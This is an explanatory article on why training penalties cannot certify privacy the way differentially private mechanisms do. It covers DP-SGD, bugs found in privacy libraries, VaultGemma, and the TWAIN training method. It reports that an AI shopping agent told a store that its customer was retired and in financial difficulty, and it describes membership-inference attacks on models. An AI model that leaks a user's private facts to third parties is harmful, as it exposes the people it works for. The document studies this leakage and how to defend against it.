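# Why training penalties cannot certify privacy the way differentially private mechanisms do

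## What a privacy claim says and why one output cannot confirm it

Differential privacy, proposed in 2006, is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on sensitive data. It limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person, and anyone who claims it has to prove that limit. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) names the 2020 US census as the definition's most prominent use so far. Developers of machine learning systems often use a training penalty instead, a term in the training objective that penalizes a model for behaving differently when a secret changes, or for being easy to attack. After training, they check the model on test cases.

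People who use training penalties and people who use differentially private mechanisms may both tell a customer that "the system keeps this private". In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST finalised guidelines to help organisations think about such claims. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy is a weaker but more precise guarantee than that.

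A person's presence in the training data may itself be private. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients, all treated there for the same illness. An outsider who learns that a particular woman's record was in the data also learns her diagnosis.

The secret may also be in the input to a deployed system. For example, a man might ask an AI shopping agent to buy cheap gardening gloves and mention in the same message that he is in debt. The agent needs the price limit, but the merchant should not learn about the debt. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) records a very similar case in a simulated store. The user had lost $400,000 when a pension fund collapsed and had gone back to work at 68. The agent repeated neither fact, but it told the store's assistant that the customer "is retired, has financial difficulties" and needed cheap gloves.

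### The definition

Two terms come first. A *mechanism* is a randomised procedure whose output distribution an analyst can work out for every possible input. A *neighbouring pair* is two datasets, or two inputs, that differ only in the one record or secret that needs protection. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

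Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the log-probability of any output may shift between neighbouring datasets D and D′, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small probability added to the bound to allow for outputs that exceed the ε limit. The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

A survey trick from 1965 shows the arithmetic. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, describe a version in which each participant answers an embarrassing yes-or-no question by flipping a coin. On tails the participant tells the truth. On heads the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer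 "no", so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. (Other mechanisms add random noise to a computed number.)

Delta causes more confusion than epsilon, and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret it. A hospital that picks one of its 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record satisfies the definition with δ = 1/10,000, as Sarwate and colleagues point out for the general case. Practitioners therefore usually keep δ far below one over the number of records. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, suggest thinking of it as roughly one in a hundred million.

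### Which pairs count as neighbours

For the hospital, neighbours are two patient datasets that differ in one record, but definitions of that difference vary. Sarwate and colleagues swap one record for another, while Gilbert and McMillan add or remove one. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a mechanism with a given ε under the add-or-remove rule may have up to twice that ε under the swap rule. The strength of the protection also depends on whether a record covers a whole person. If the woman visited the hospital six times and each visit is a record, a limit for one record is a much weaker limit for her. *Why not differential privacy?*, by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, discusses an app that publishes new statistics every day. Its makers may be able to protect each user's data for a single day, but the total privacy loss for someone who uses the app for years has no bound.

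For the shopping agent, neighbours are two messages that contain the same request and differ only in the private facts. For example, the customer might mention a debt in one and a new hobby in the other. The privacy claim has no clear meaning until someone decides which facts belong to the request and which are private. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, made this decision by hand for 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay. In one example, an agent shopping for affordable glucose test strips needs to know about the user's diabetes but not about the divorce or the income of $1,000 a month. The facts the agent needs are the same in both neighbouring messages. The customer's wish for *cheap* gloves may itself hint at money trouble, and a privacy claim about the debt does not cover that hint.

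The definition is strict mainly because it covers "every pair" and "every set of outputs". It must hold even for pairs that differ in the strangest patient record the hospital could ever hold. It also covers output patterns that nobody thought to look for, provided that the output includes everything the observer sees. When the observer is a merchant, that means an agent's searches, clicks and cart contents as well as its messages. Roh and colleagues found that agents revealed unnecessary facts through such behaviour five times as often as through what they typed.

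### Why a single output settles nothing

Suppose the agent sends the merchant the message "cheap gardening gloves, size medium", which doesn't mention money trouble. If the agent writes this terse line only for customers in debt, and something chattier for everyone else, the merchant can still infer the debt from the terseness. Now suppose the message does mention financial difficulties. If the agent would have written it with the same probability for a customer without a debt, the merchant learns nothing about the debt from it, so the agent hasn't leaked the debt, though it has the separate fault of making up hardships.

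The hospital's case works the same way. A model that recites the woman's record has usually breached her privacy, because a model trained on the neighbouring dataset, which lacks her record, would almost never have produced that text. The definition compares two output distributions, so one output, which is a single draw from one of them, can neither satisfy nor violate the inequality.

Judging privacy by inspecting the output alone has failed before. Older anonymisation methods, as Sarwate and colleagues recount, measured privacy on the released data and ignored the procedure that produced them. Latanya Sweeney showed that even without names, postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census, a result that Cyffers (2025) cites in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* among the failures of that approach. The agent that bought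 the gardening gloves passed a similar inspection. He and colleagues asked one language model whether the conversation revealed any of the customer's private circumstances, and it put the probability at 0.002. But when they had a model compare the same conversation against two customer profiles, the real one and a neighbour who had started a small side business, it estimated that the conversation was about 29 times as likely to come from the real customer.

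Computer scientists call a requirement of this type a *hyperproperty*. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines the term as a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on what other runs are possible. An ordinary requirement, such as "never write to the network after reading from a file", applies to each run separately, so an inspector can check the runs one at a time.

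Two runs can expose a leak in a deterministic system. *Hypercontracts* (2021) gives the example of two runs that start from the same public state and end in different public states. A randomised mechanism can give different outputs even on the same input, so two different outputs do not prove a leak, and the evidence has to concern the probabilities of outputs.

### What ε means for an attacker

The inequality has a direct reading as a limit on attacks. Take the outsider who wants to know whether the woman's record was in the training data, a type of attack called membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "present". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate, meaning how often the attacker answers "present" when the record is there. Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, how often the attacker gives that answer when the record is absent.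 So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Since S can be any set of outputs, the cap applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset. The table gives the cap for δ close to zero.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.001% false-positive rate |
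|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.055% |
| 8 | no limit (the formula gives 2,981%) | 3.0% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates one false alarm in a hundred finds at most 2.7% of the records that are in the dataset, which is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 8, this formula sets no limit on the same attacker. The mirror-image inequality, with D and D′ swapped, still applies, but it only requires the attacker to miss at least about one record in 3,000. A guarantee at ε = 8 does limit attackers who tolerate almost no false alarms, as the last column shows.

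Developers have a reason to accept large values of ε. Cyffers reports that an image classifier trained with full differential privacy at ε = 8 reaches 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, against about 90% without it. She also argues that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. For example, a mechanism that reports which of 3,790 emoji a person chose, and sometimes replaces the true one with another at random, still gives a false answer a quarter of the time at ε of about 9.3. Her argument is fair for secrets with thousands of possible values, provided the attacker has not narrowed them down, but it gives little reassurance about the woman in the hospital data, because the question about her has only two possible answers.

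He and colleagues use a different measure, the *distinguishing advantage*, which is how much better than a coin flip an observer can tell the two members of a pair apart. It ranges from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for certainty. The best possible advantage equals the *total variation distance* between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the coin-flip survey it is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, so the best observer guesses right three times in four.

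The two measures rank systems differently. A proven cap of 0.03 on the advantage means ε = 0 with δ = 0.03 in differential privacy. An agent could meet this seemingly strict cap by revealing the debt in 3% of its sessions and leaking nothing about it in the rest.

### Four claims that people call privacy

The strongest claim, the kind differential privacy makes, bounds leakage for every neighbouring pair. The patient with the rarest condition gets the same ε as everyone else, and nobody has to predict which patients or debts the system will handle. A *certificate* is a justified upper bound on leakage for every pair in a stated set, under stated assumptions.

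A bound that holds only for most randomly drawn pairs is weaker than one that holds for every pair. Gilbert and McMillan study a formal version called random differential privacy, in which the bound may fail for a small share of the pairs. Whether that is tolerable depends on who falls into that share, and the failures may not be spread evenly. Desfontaines notes that people with unusual data may never get good protection under such a claim. The claim also depends on a model of the population that supplies the pairs, and if the model is wrong, more people may be exposed than expected.

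A small average difference is an even weaker guarantee. Suppose the distinguishing advantage averages 0.01 over a hundred pairs of customers. It could be 0.01 for every pair, or it could be zero for ninety-nine pairs and 1 for the last, whose secret the merchant can read without error. The average gives only a rough bound on how many pairs can have a large advantage. In this case, at most ten of the hundred can have an advantage of 0.1 or more. The training objective of He and colleagues is this kind of average over sampled pairs.

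The weakest claim is that none of the attacks tried so far has worked. Desfontaines calls it a red flag when the maker of an anonymisation method responds to doubts by demanding a working attack, since this shifts the burden of proof onto the people whose data are at stake. He also says that a successful attack seldom ends the argument, because the makers patch the method and declare it safe again, until a slightly modified attack breaks it. Failed attacks are still worth reporting when the attackers were strong and well informed, but they don't establish an upper limit on leakage. For example, a merchant who learned nothing from an agent's messages may still learn something from its clicks.

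## How a differentially private mechanism earns its bound

The designer of a differentially private mechanism can prove an upper limit on its leakage before seeing any data. The proof starts from the *sensitivity* of the quantity to be published, which is the most that quantity can change between any two neighbouring datasets. The designer then adds enough random noise to mask a change of that size.

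### The Laplace mechanism

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to publish their mean salary, and the headcount is already public. Two payrolls are neighbours if they differ in one person's salary. The sensitivity of the plain mean has no limit, because the changed salary could be any number. So the company first clips the data, counting every salary above 200,000 as 200,000 and every negative entry as 0. Changing one salary now moves the total by at most 200,000 and the mean by at most 200, so the sensitivity, written Δ, is 200.

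The company then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A scale b sets its width. If the true mean is m, the probability density of publishing the value x is

p(x) = (1/2b) · e^(−|x − m|/b).

For a neighbouring payroll with mean m′, the density p′(x) has the same form with m′ in place of m. Dividing one by the other gives

p(x) / p′(x) = e^((|x − m′| − |x − m|)/b).

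The distance from x to m′ can exceed the distance from x to m by at most |m − m′|, and |m − m′| is at most Δ. The exponent is therefore at most Δ/b. If the company sets b = Δ/ε, then

p(x) ≤ e^ε · p′(x) for every x.

Summing both sides over all values x in a set S gives Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], which is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

For ε = 0.5 the company needs b = 200/0.5 = 400. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, changing one person's salary can make any published figure at most about 1.65 times as likely. The published mean is off by 400 on average, and by more than 1,200 about one time in twenty. That is a small error for a mean salary of 60,000. A company with ten employees would have a sensitivity of 20,000 and an average error of 40,000, so its published figure would be useless.

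The proof doesn't depend on the actual salaries, so nobody has to find the employee with the most influence on the mean or guess who might join next year. A salary of 50 million counts as 200,000, as does an even larger number entered by mistake. However, the clipping range must be chosen without using the data. If the company took the highest salary on its payroll as the upper limit, one person's pay would determine the amount of noise, and the proof would no longer hold. As long as the range doesn't depend on the data, a poor choice makes the mean less accurate but doesn't weaken the privacy.

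For long lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, designers usually prefer normal (Gaussian) noise. The ratio of two normal densities grows without limit far from the centre, so no finite ε covers every output, and δ has to cover the improbable tail. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites a simple rule for setting the amount of noise. Under that rule, the salary figure would need normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1,900 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 566.

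The advantage reverses for long lists because Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers, while normal noise has to scale with the length of the change as a vector. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a million numbers has an absolute sum of 1,000.

### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Anyone can compute whatever they like from a private output without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the company rounds its noisy mean to the nearest thousand. The rounded figure is 60,000 exactly when the unrounded one falls between 59,500 and 60,500. The inequality holds for every set of outputs, including that range, so it holds for the rounded figure too. The same argument works for any other calculation. If the calculation uses random numbers of its own, the inequality holds for each possible draw and so also holds on average.

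The post-processing property holds only if the later calculation does not use the secret data again. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found code that broke this rule in Synthcity, a library for generating artificial datasets. The code correctly made a noisy choice from a list, but then looked up the exact private value behind that choice and used it to decide what to do next.

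Composition concerns repeated releases. Suppose the company publishes the mean every month with fresh noise. The joint density of any two published figures is the product of their densities, so the ratio between neighbouring payrolls is at most e^0.5 · e^0.5 = e^1, and the ε values add up. After twelve months ε is 6, and a sequence of figures can be up to 403 times likelier under one payroll than under its neighbour. Privacy weakens because an observer can average the twelve figures and cancel much of the noise. The ε values still add up if the company decides what to publish in February after seeing January's figure, since the bound for the second release applies whatever the first one was. When the mechanisms have a δ, the δ values add up as well.

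Group privacy extends a guarantee for one record to several. Removing the woman's six hospital visits one at a time gives a chain of seven datasets in which consecutive datasets are neighbours. If the mechanism has ε = 0.5 per visit, each removal can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing all six can therefore change it by a factor of at most e^3, or about 20, so the guarantee for her whole record has ε = 3.

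δ grows faster than that. If P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the same event under three consecutive datasets in such a chain, then P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

### Training a model with noise

A trained model is also an output computed from data, and noise can be added either during training or to the finished weights. For neural networks, Abadi and colleagues add it during training, with an algorithm now known as DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). They rejected adding it to the finished weights because in general nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

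Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of records and computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each record independently with probability q.
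2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights in the opposite direction.
6. Keep an account of the privacy loss, and compute ε and δ for the whole run at the end.

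Clipping limits the length of each gradient, as the salary range limited pay. With C = 1, clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.3 unchanged and shrinks one of length 50 to length 1. The limit holds for every record, including the rarest patient's, one with impossible values, and one designed by an attacker.

For the privacy bound to hold, the software must clip each record's gradient before averaging. Developers who clip for reasons unrelated to privacy can usually average first and clip afterwards. In that order, one record with an enormous gradient could dominate the average and reverse the direction of the clipped result, a change of 2C however large the batch. When the software clips each record's gradient first, adding a record to a batch of 1,000 moves the average by only about a thousandth of C.

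The proof's limit on each step holds for any weights the model might have at that point, so a model that learns nothing gets the same ε as a good one. Abadi and colleagues also allow for an attacker who can read the model's weights and who chose every other training record. Post-processing then extends the bound to everything the finished model writes, but only with respect to the training records.

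A training run can take thousands of steps, and adding up the ε of each step would give a huge total. The actual total is smaller because most batches don't include any given record, and because the evidence from different steps partly cancels, since the noise makes a record look present in some steps and absent in others. The total therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

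Abadi and colleagues developed a tighter way to do this accounting. They define the *privacy loss* of an output as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. Their method bounds how widely this loss can vary at each step, adds up the bounds, and converts the sum into ε and δ only at the end. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, they obtain ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

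Against an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate, ε = 1.26 caps the true-positive rate at about 3.5%, while ε = 9.34 sets no cap. Both values describe the same model, trained on the same data with the same noise, but the smaller one comes from a tighter mathematical analysis. A proven ε is an upper limit, and the actual leakage may be well below it.

### Which neighbours the proof compares

With a clipping norm of 1, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1. Replacing a record can change it by up to 2, which happens when the old and new gradients both have norm 1 and point in opposite directions. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) compares replacement with a third option, *zero-out* neighbours, in which a blank with a gradient of zero takes the record's place. The sum then changes by at most 1, and the number of records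 stays the same.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out that published analyses of DP-SGD are not all based on the same choice. Two developers can therefore run the same algorithm with the same noise and report different values of ε.

Most differential privacy libraries assume that the two datasets being compared differ by one added or removed record. This fits an outsider who wants to know whether a woman was a patient. But her employer may already know that she was, and want the result of a particular test. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets that both contain her but have different results for that test, so her record is replaced instead of added or removed.

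In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models with DP-SGD, half with one version of a target record and half with another, and then tried to tell the two groups apart. The success rate of such an attack puts a lower limit on ε. In one experiment, they retrained the last layer of a pretrained image classifier on 500 images. The measured leakage exceeded the ε calculated for adding or removing a record and stayed close to the ε for replacing one. This is consistent with the theorem, because an add-or-remove guarantee does not provide the same ε against replacement.

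The excess shrank when each record appeared in fewer batches. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, swapping in a specially designed record no longer pushed the leakage past the add-or-remove figure. To exceed it, an attacker had to insert gradients directly into the training.

A developer who wants to protect a test result should still report the privacy bound for replacing a record. Group privacy gives a safe bound by doubling ε and multiplying δ by 1 + e^ε. For DP-SGD, Pradhan and colleagues recommend computing the bound directly, which gives a tighter result.

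### Errors in proofs and in code

A privacy proof protects people only if developers run the algorithm it describes. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) reported a mismatch between the usual proof and much of the software in how they handle division by the batch size. The proof covers the noisy sum of gradients and treats the division as post-processing. But the software computes the divisor from the private dataset, so under the add-or-remove rule the divisor can differ between neighbouring datasets.

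Suppose one dataset has four records, its neighbour has five, and every batch contains every record. The software divides the same noise by 4 for the first dataset and by 5 for the second, so the noise is a fifth smaller for the second. An observer could hardly detect this from a single noisy number, but an update to a model with 20,000 weights contains 20,000 samples of the noise, which is enough to measure its spread.

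Wang and colleagues tested one training step of four published methods on datasets of four and five images, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. Such tiny datasets favour the attack; with 60,000 images, the two divisors differ by less than 0.002%. They calculated that three of the four methods still have a weaker one-step guarantee at that size than their developers claimed. But this result compares provable guarantees, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of a possible violation rather than a demonstrated one.

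A developer can fix the divisor in advance, or adopt a neighbour definition under which both datasets have the same size. The divisor is then the same for both neighbours, so the division is post-processing and the usual bound holds.

Programming errors are more common. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations. They ran each program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and compared the values that reached the noise step. The table gives some of their findings.

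| Library | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | The code clipped the data but then computed the statistic from the unclipped original | One outlier can move the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib | The code used only the lower end of a variable's range to compute a sensitivity | The noise can be too small or absent |
| Synthcity | The formula for the noise gives zero at one possible setting | The program releases the exact value |
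| MOSTLY AI | The code ran two noisy computations and counted one | The real ε is twice the reported one |
| Private-PGM | The code underestimated the sensitivity of a difference between two private quantities | The real ε exceeds the stated one |

The SmartNoise error is like a company clipping its salaries, calculating a noise scale of 400 and then averaging the original, unclipped salaries. For Private-PGM, the algorithm's designers had used the correct sensitivity, 4, in their own code. The mistake apparently entered when the algorithm moved to a new software package.

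Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more. They found no violations in several other libraries, including Google's JAX-Privacy, but they warn that a clean result does not prove the code correct. Their tests cover only the datasets and program paths they tried.

### A language model with a proven bound

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open language model with one billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) used it as a test case, comparing it with conventionally trained models.

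Google trained VaultGemma using DP-SGD, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 0.00000000011 (about one in nine billion) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Practitioners usually want δ to be far below one over the number of records. Here it is close to that value, since the training data, some 13 trillion tokens, would fill roughly 13 billion sequences. This is less worrying than it would be for a mechanism that publishes a random record, because with normally distributed noise the same training run also satisfies the definition with a much smaller δ if ε is somewhat larger.

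The analysis uses zero-out neighbours, so both datasets have the same size, which avoids the problem with the divisor. The code builds on JAX-Privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) cautions that differentially private training is hard to add to an existing training library, and hard to audit there, because all its components must fit together tightly.

Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal grows with the batch. Even so, privacy substantially reduced performance. VaultGemma scores 11% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scores 40%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

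The unit of protection is a sequence, not a person or a document. A long document spans several sequences, and facts about one person may appear on hundreds of web pages. Copies also count separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, group privacy gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, that bound rules out almost no realistic attack. A calculation specific to DP-SGD might give a tighter bound, but the published ε of 2 does not apply to the group.

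Experimental results are consistent with this reading. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and detected no case in which it reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model with a similar training recipe but no differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often it contained each passage. Their result is compatible with the guarantee, which limits the influence of one copy.

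The guarantee also covers only the data from Google's training run. If a hospital continued training VaultGemma on patient records without DP-SGD, those records would have no protection. If the hospital instead used DP-SGD to adapt a conventional model, the bound would cover its patients but not the people in the original training data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. If the shopping agent ran on VaultGemma, the ε of 2 would not protect the customer in debt, because his debt is in the message he typed and not in the training data.

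## How training penalties teach a model to ignore a secret

Developers can aim a training penalty at either kind of secret, including the debt in the customer's message, which DP-SGD does not cover. Training then looks for weights that minimise

task loss + λ × average over sampled pairs of d(f(x), f(x′)).

The task loss is the model's ordinary error. The model's output for the input x is f(x), x′ is the same input with a different secret, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for similar behaviour. Suppose a model has a task loss of 0.50 and an average difference of 0.20, and a change to its parameters would make these 0.55 and 0.05. With λ = 1, the change lowers the total, which is the task loss plus λ times the average difference, from 0.70 to 0.60, so training favours it. With λ = 0.1, the change raises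 the total from 0.52 to 0.555, so training rejects it.

Developers can produce the pairs for short comments by swapping one word for another, but a backstory about a lost pension needs a rewrite, which they now leave to a language model. For a secret in the training data, a true neighbouring pair consists of two datasets that differ in one record, and comparing them would mean training a second model for every record. To save computation, developers usually settle for comparing one model's behaviour on records from its training data with its behaviour on similar records from elsewhere.

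The developer also decides which outputs to compare and how. A penalty on an agent's search queries does not penalise leaks in its messages. If the output is a single number, d can be the difference between the two values. Conversations can't be subtracted this way, so developers often have a second model guess which member of the pair produced the conversation, and penalise the agent when the guess is right.

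No formula sets λ the way one sets the Laplace noise, so developers train with several values and keep the one with the best test results. The same λ can put strong pressure on one system and almost none on another, so a customer cannot infer anything about privacy from its value.

### Early penalties for fairness and membership

Paired penalties for text came out of research on fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that flags toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their remedy, *counterfactual logit pairing*, penalizes the difference between the classifier's logits (the logarithms of the odds) for paired sentences. The logits for these two sentences are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds 7.8 to the penalty before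 multiplication by λ. During training, the researchers replaced the identity words in each comment with others chosen at random from a list of 35.

Without the penalty, swapping identity words in harmless comments changed the predicted probability by 0.140 on average. The average change fell to 0.071 with λ = 0.05, 0.007 with λ = 1 and 0.002 with λ = 5, while the classifier's overall performance stayed about the same. At the highest setting, both example sentences scored 14%. The classifier's vectors for the identity words had become nearly parallel, so it was treating the words almost as synonyms.

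The effect barely carried over to 12 identity terms that Garg and colleagues had kept out of training, where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The penalty also caused errors where the swapped word matters. The penalised model gave similar scores to pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", although only the first is an insult. A shopping agent would make the same kind of error if its developers trained it to ignore diabetes when the customer wants glucose test strips.

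Google has since added the method to its machine learning software. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* suggests it for models whose predictions change merely because a text names an identity group, and mentions that Perspective API, a tool for screening comments, had this problem.

In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) used a penalty to protect training records, basing it on a trained attack model instead of a fixed distance. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes two parts to each training step. First, the attack model gets better at telling training records from other records using the classifier's predictions. Then the classifier's weights are adjusted so that it predicts well and misleads the attack model.

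One experiment tested the penalty on a classifier that sorts customers into 100 types from their shopping records. Without the penalty, the attack recognised training records with 67.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With λ = 3, the attack's accuracy fell to 51.6%, and the classifier's accuracy on new customers fell from 80.1% to 76.5%. Raising λ to 10 reduced the attack's accuracy to 50.6%, but the classifier's fell by another six points. Penalising large weights, a standard method against overfitting, could also reduce the attack's accuracy to 50.6%, but the classifier's accuracy was then only 32.1%.

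Nasr and colleagues called the result a guarantee because, they argued, no attacker could do better than the one the classifier had trained against. This is true only if training finds the strongest possible attack, an assumption that later attacks tested. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledged that their method protects only the dataset at hand, while differential privacy covers every possible training dataset.

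### TWAIN, a penalty for shopping agents

After finding that their agent told a store about its customer's financial difficulties, He and colleagues used a training penalty to stop the leak. They call the method Twin-World Indistinguishability training, or TWAIN.

The first step is to build a twin of each customer's message, which a language model does by changing every private detail and keeping the request the same. A collapsed pension fund becomes a small side business, and a daughter's opioid addiction becomes chronic migraines. About half of the replacements are ordinary facts, and the rest are sensitive facts of another kind. The model replaces the private details instead of deleting them because deletion would shorten the message and change its style, and an observer could then tell the two versions apart for reasons unrelated to the secret. Automatic checks reject a twin if the end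 of the message, which contains the request, has changed or if key words from an original detail remain.

The agent then shops for both customers, and a second language model, the *distinguisher*, takes the merchant's place. It receives everything the merchant would see: the messages to the store's assistant, the searches, the products viewed and the cart. It also receives both private profiles and estimates how likely each is to be the customer's. The distinguisher is a copy of the agent from before training and stays fixed as the agent changes.

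The software corrects the model's answer in two ways to produce a usable score. Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the software runs the query with the profiles in both orders and averages the results. A model may also rate one profile as likelier before it has seen any evidence, so the software repeats the query with an empty log and subtracts that result. The corrected score estimates the *log-likelihood ratio*, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the session is for the real customer than for the twin. A score of 0 means the session is equally likely for both customers, and a score of 3 means it is about 20 times likelier for the real one.

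In the shopping experiments the agent's reward is

task success − 0.5 × score, with the score limited to the range from 0 to 3.

An agent that buys suitable gloves in a session with a score of 0.4 earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Before training, the agent told the store about the gardener's retirement, money trouble and chaotic home, and the session scored 9.37. Even if it had bought the right gloves, the agent would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for that session, which is worse than buying nothing and revealing nothing. The upper limit keeps one very revealing session from outweighing the others. The lower limit means the agent earns nothing extra for pointing the merchant to the wrong customer, since doing that also depends on the secret.

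The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. For each pair of twins, the agent shops four times as the real customer and four times as the twin. The software compares each session's reward with the average of all eight and adjusts the agent based on the difference. Both customers want the same product, so the task is equally hard in every session.

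He and colleagues prove that an exact, uncapped version of this penalty would restrict every possible observer, but TWAIN trains on a language model's estimate of the penalty, capped at 3.

### How well TWAIN worked

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It was trained on 200 generated shopping tasks and then tested on 128 tasks from the collection by Roh and colleagues, with customers who were not in the training tasks. In the harder version of the task, the store's search never returns a suitable product. The agent has to describe at least half of the customer's requirements to the store's assistant, which also asks about the customer's health, family, work or money. Two larger models not used in training, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, then tried to tell the twins apart. The table gives the results against Qwen3-32B after 60 training steps, with the distinguishing advantage on a scale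 from 0 to 100.

| Defence on the hard shopping task | Task success (%) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 80.9 |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 62.3 | 78.9 |
| Rewriting the customer's message to drop private details | 35.2 | 1.2 |
| Training for task success alone | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| Training with a penalty on revealing search queries | 91.2 | 86.3 |
| Training with a penalty on mentioning private facts | 90.2 | 50.8 |
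| TWAIN | 83.8 | 3.1 |

An advantage of 80.9 means that the observer picked the right customer about nine times in ten. At 3.1 it was right 51.6% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The advantage fell from 53.9 to 4.1 against gpt-oss-120b. Task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8% with the penalty, but training for success alone raised it to 87.7%, so the penalty lowered success by about four points. Training for success alone also made the leak worse.

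The trained agent asked for a simple, cheap pair of work gloves in almost the same words for both customers, and bought the same product. It did not answer the store's question about the customer's life. An agent could also satisfy the penalty by telling the same invented story for every customer, so He and colleagues had a language model check the messages. It found no invented circumstances, and in 98.4% of the sessions the agent described only what the customer wanted to buy.

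They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A penalty that covered only the search queries left the advantage at 92.2, because the agent was leaking through its messages. Without the two corrections to the distinguisher's score, the advantage was still 78.5.

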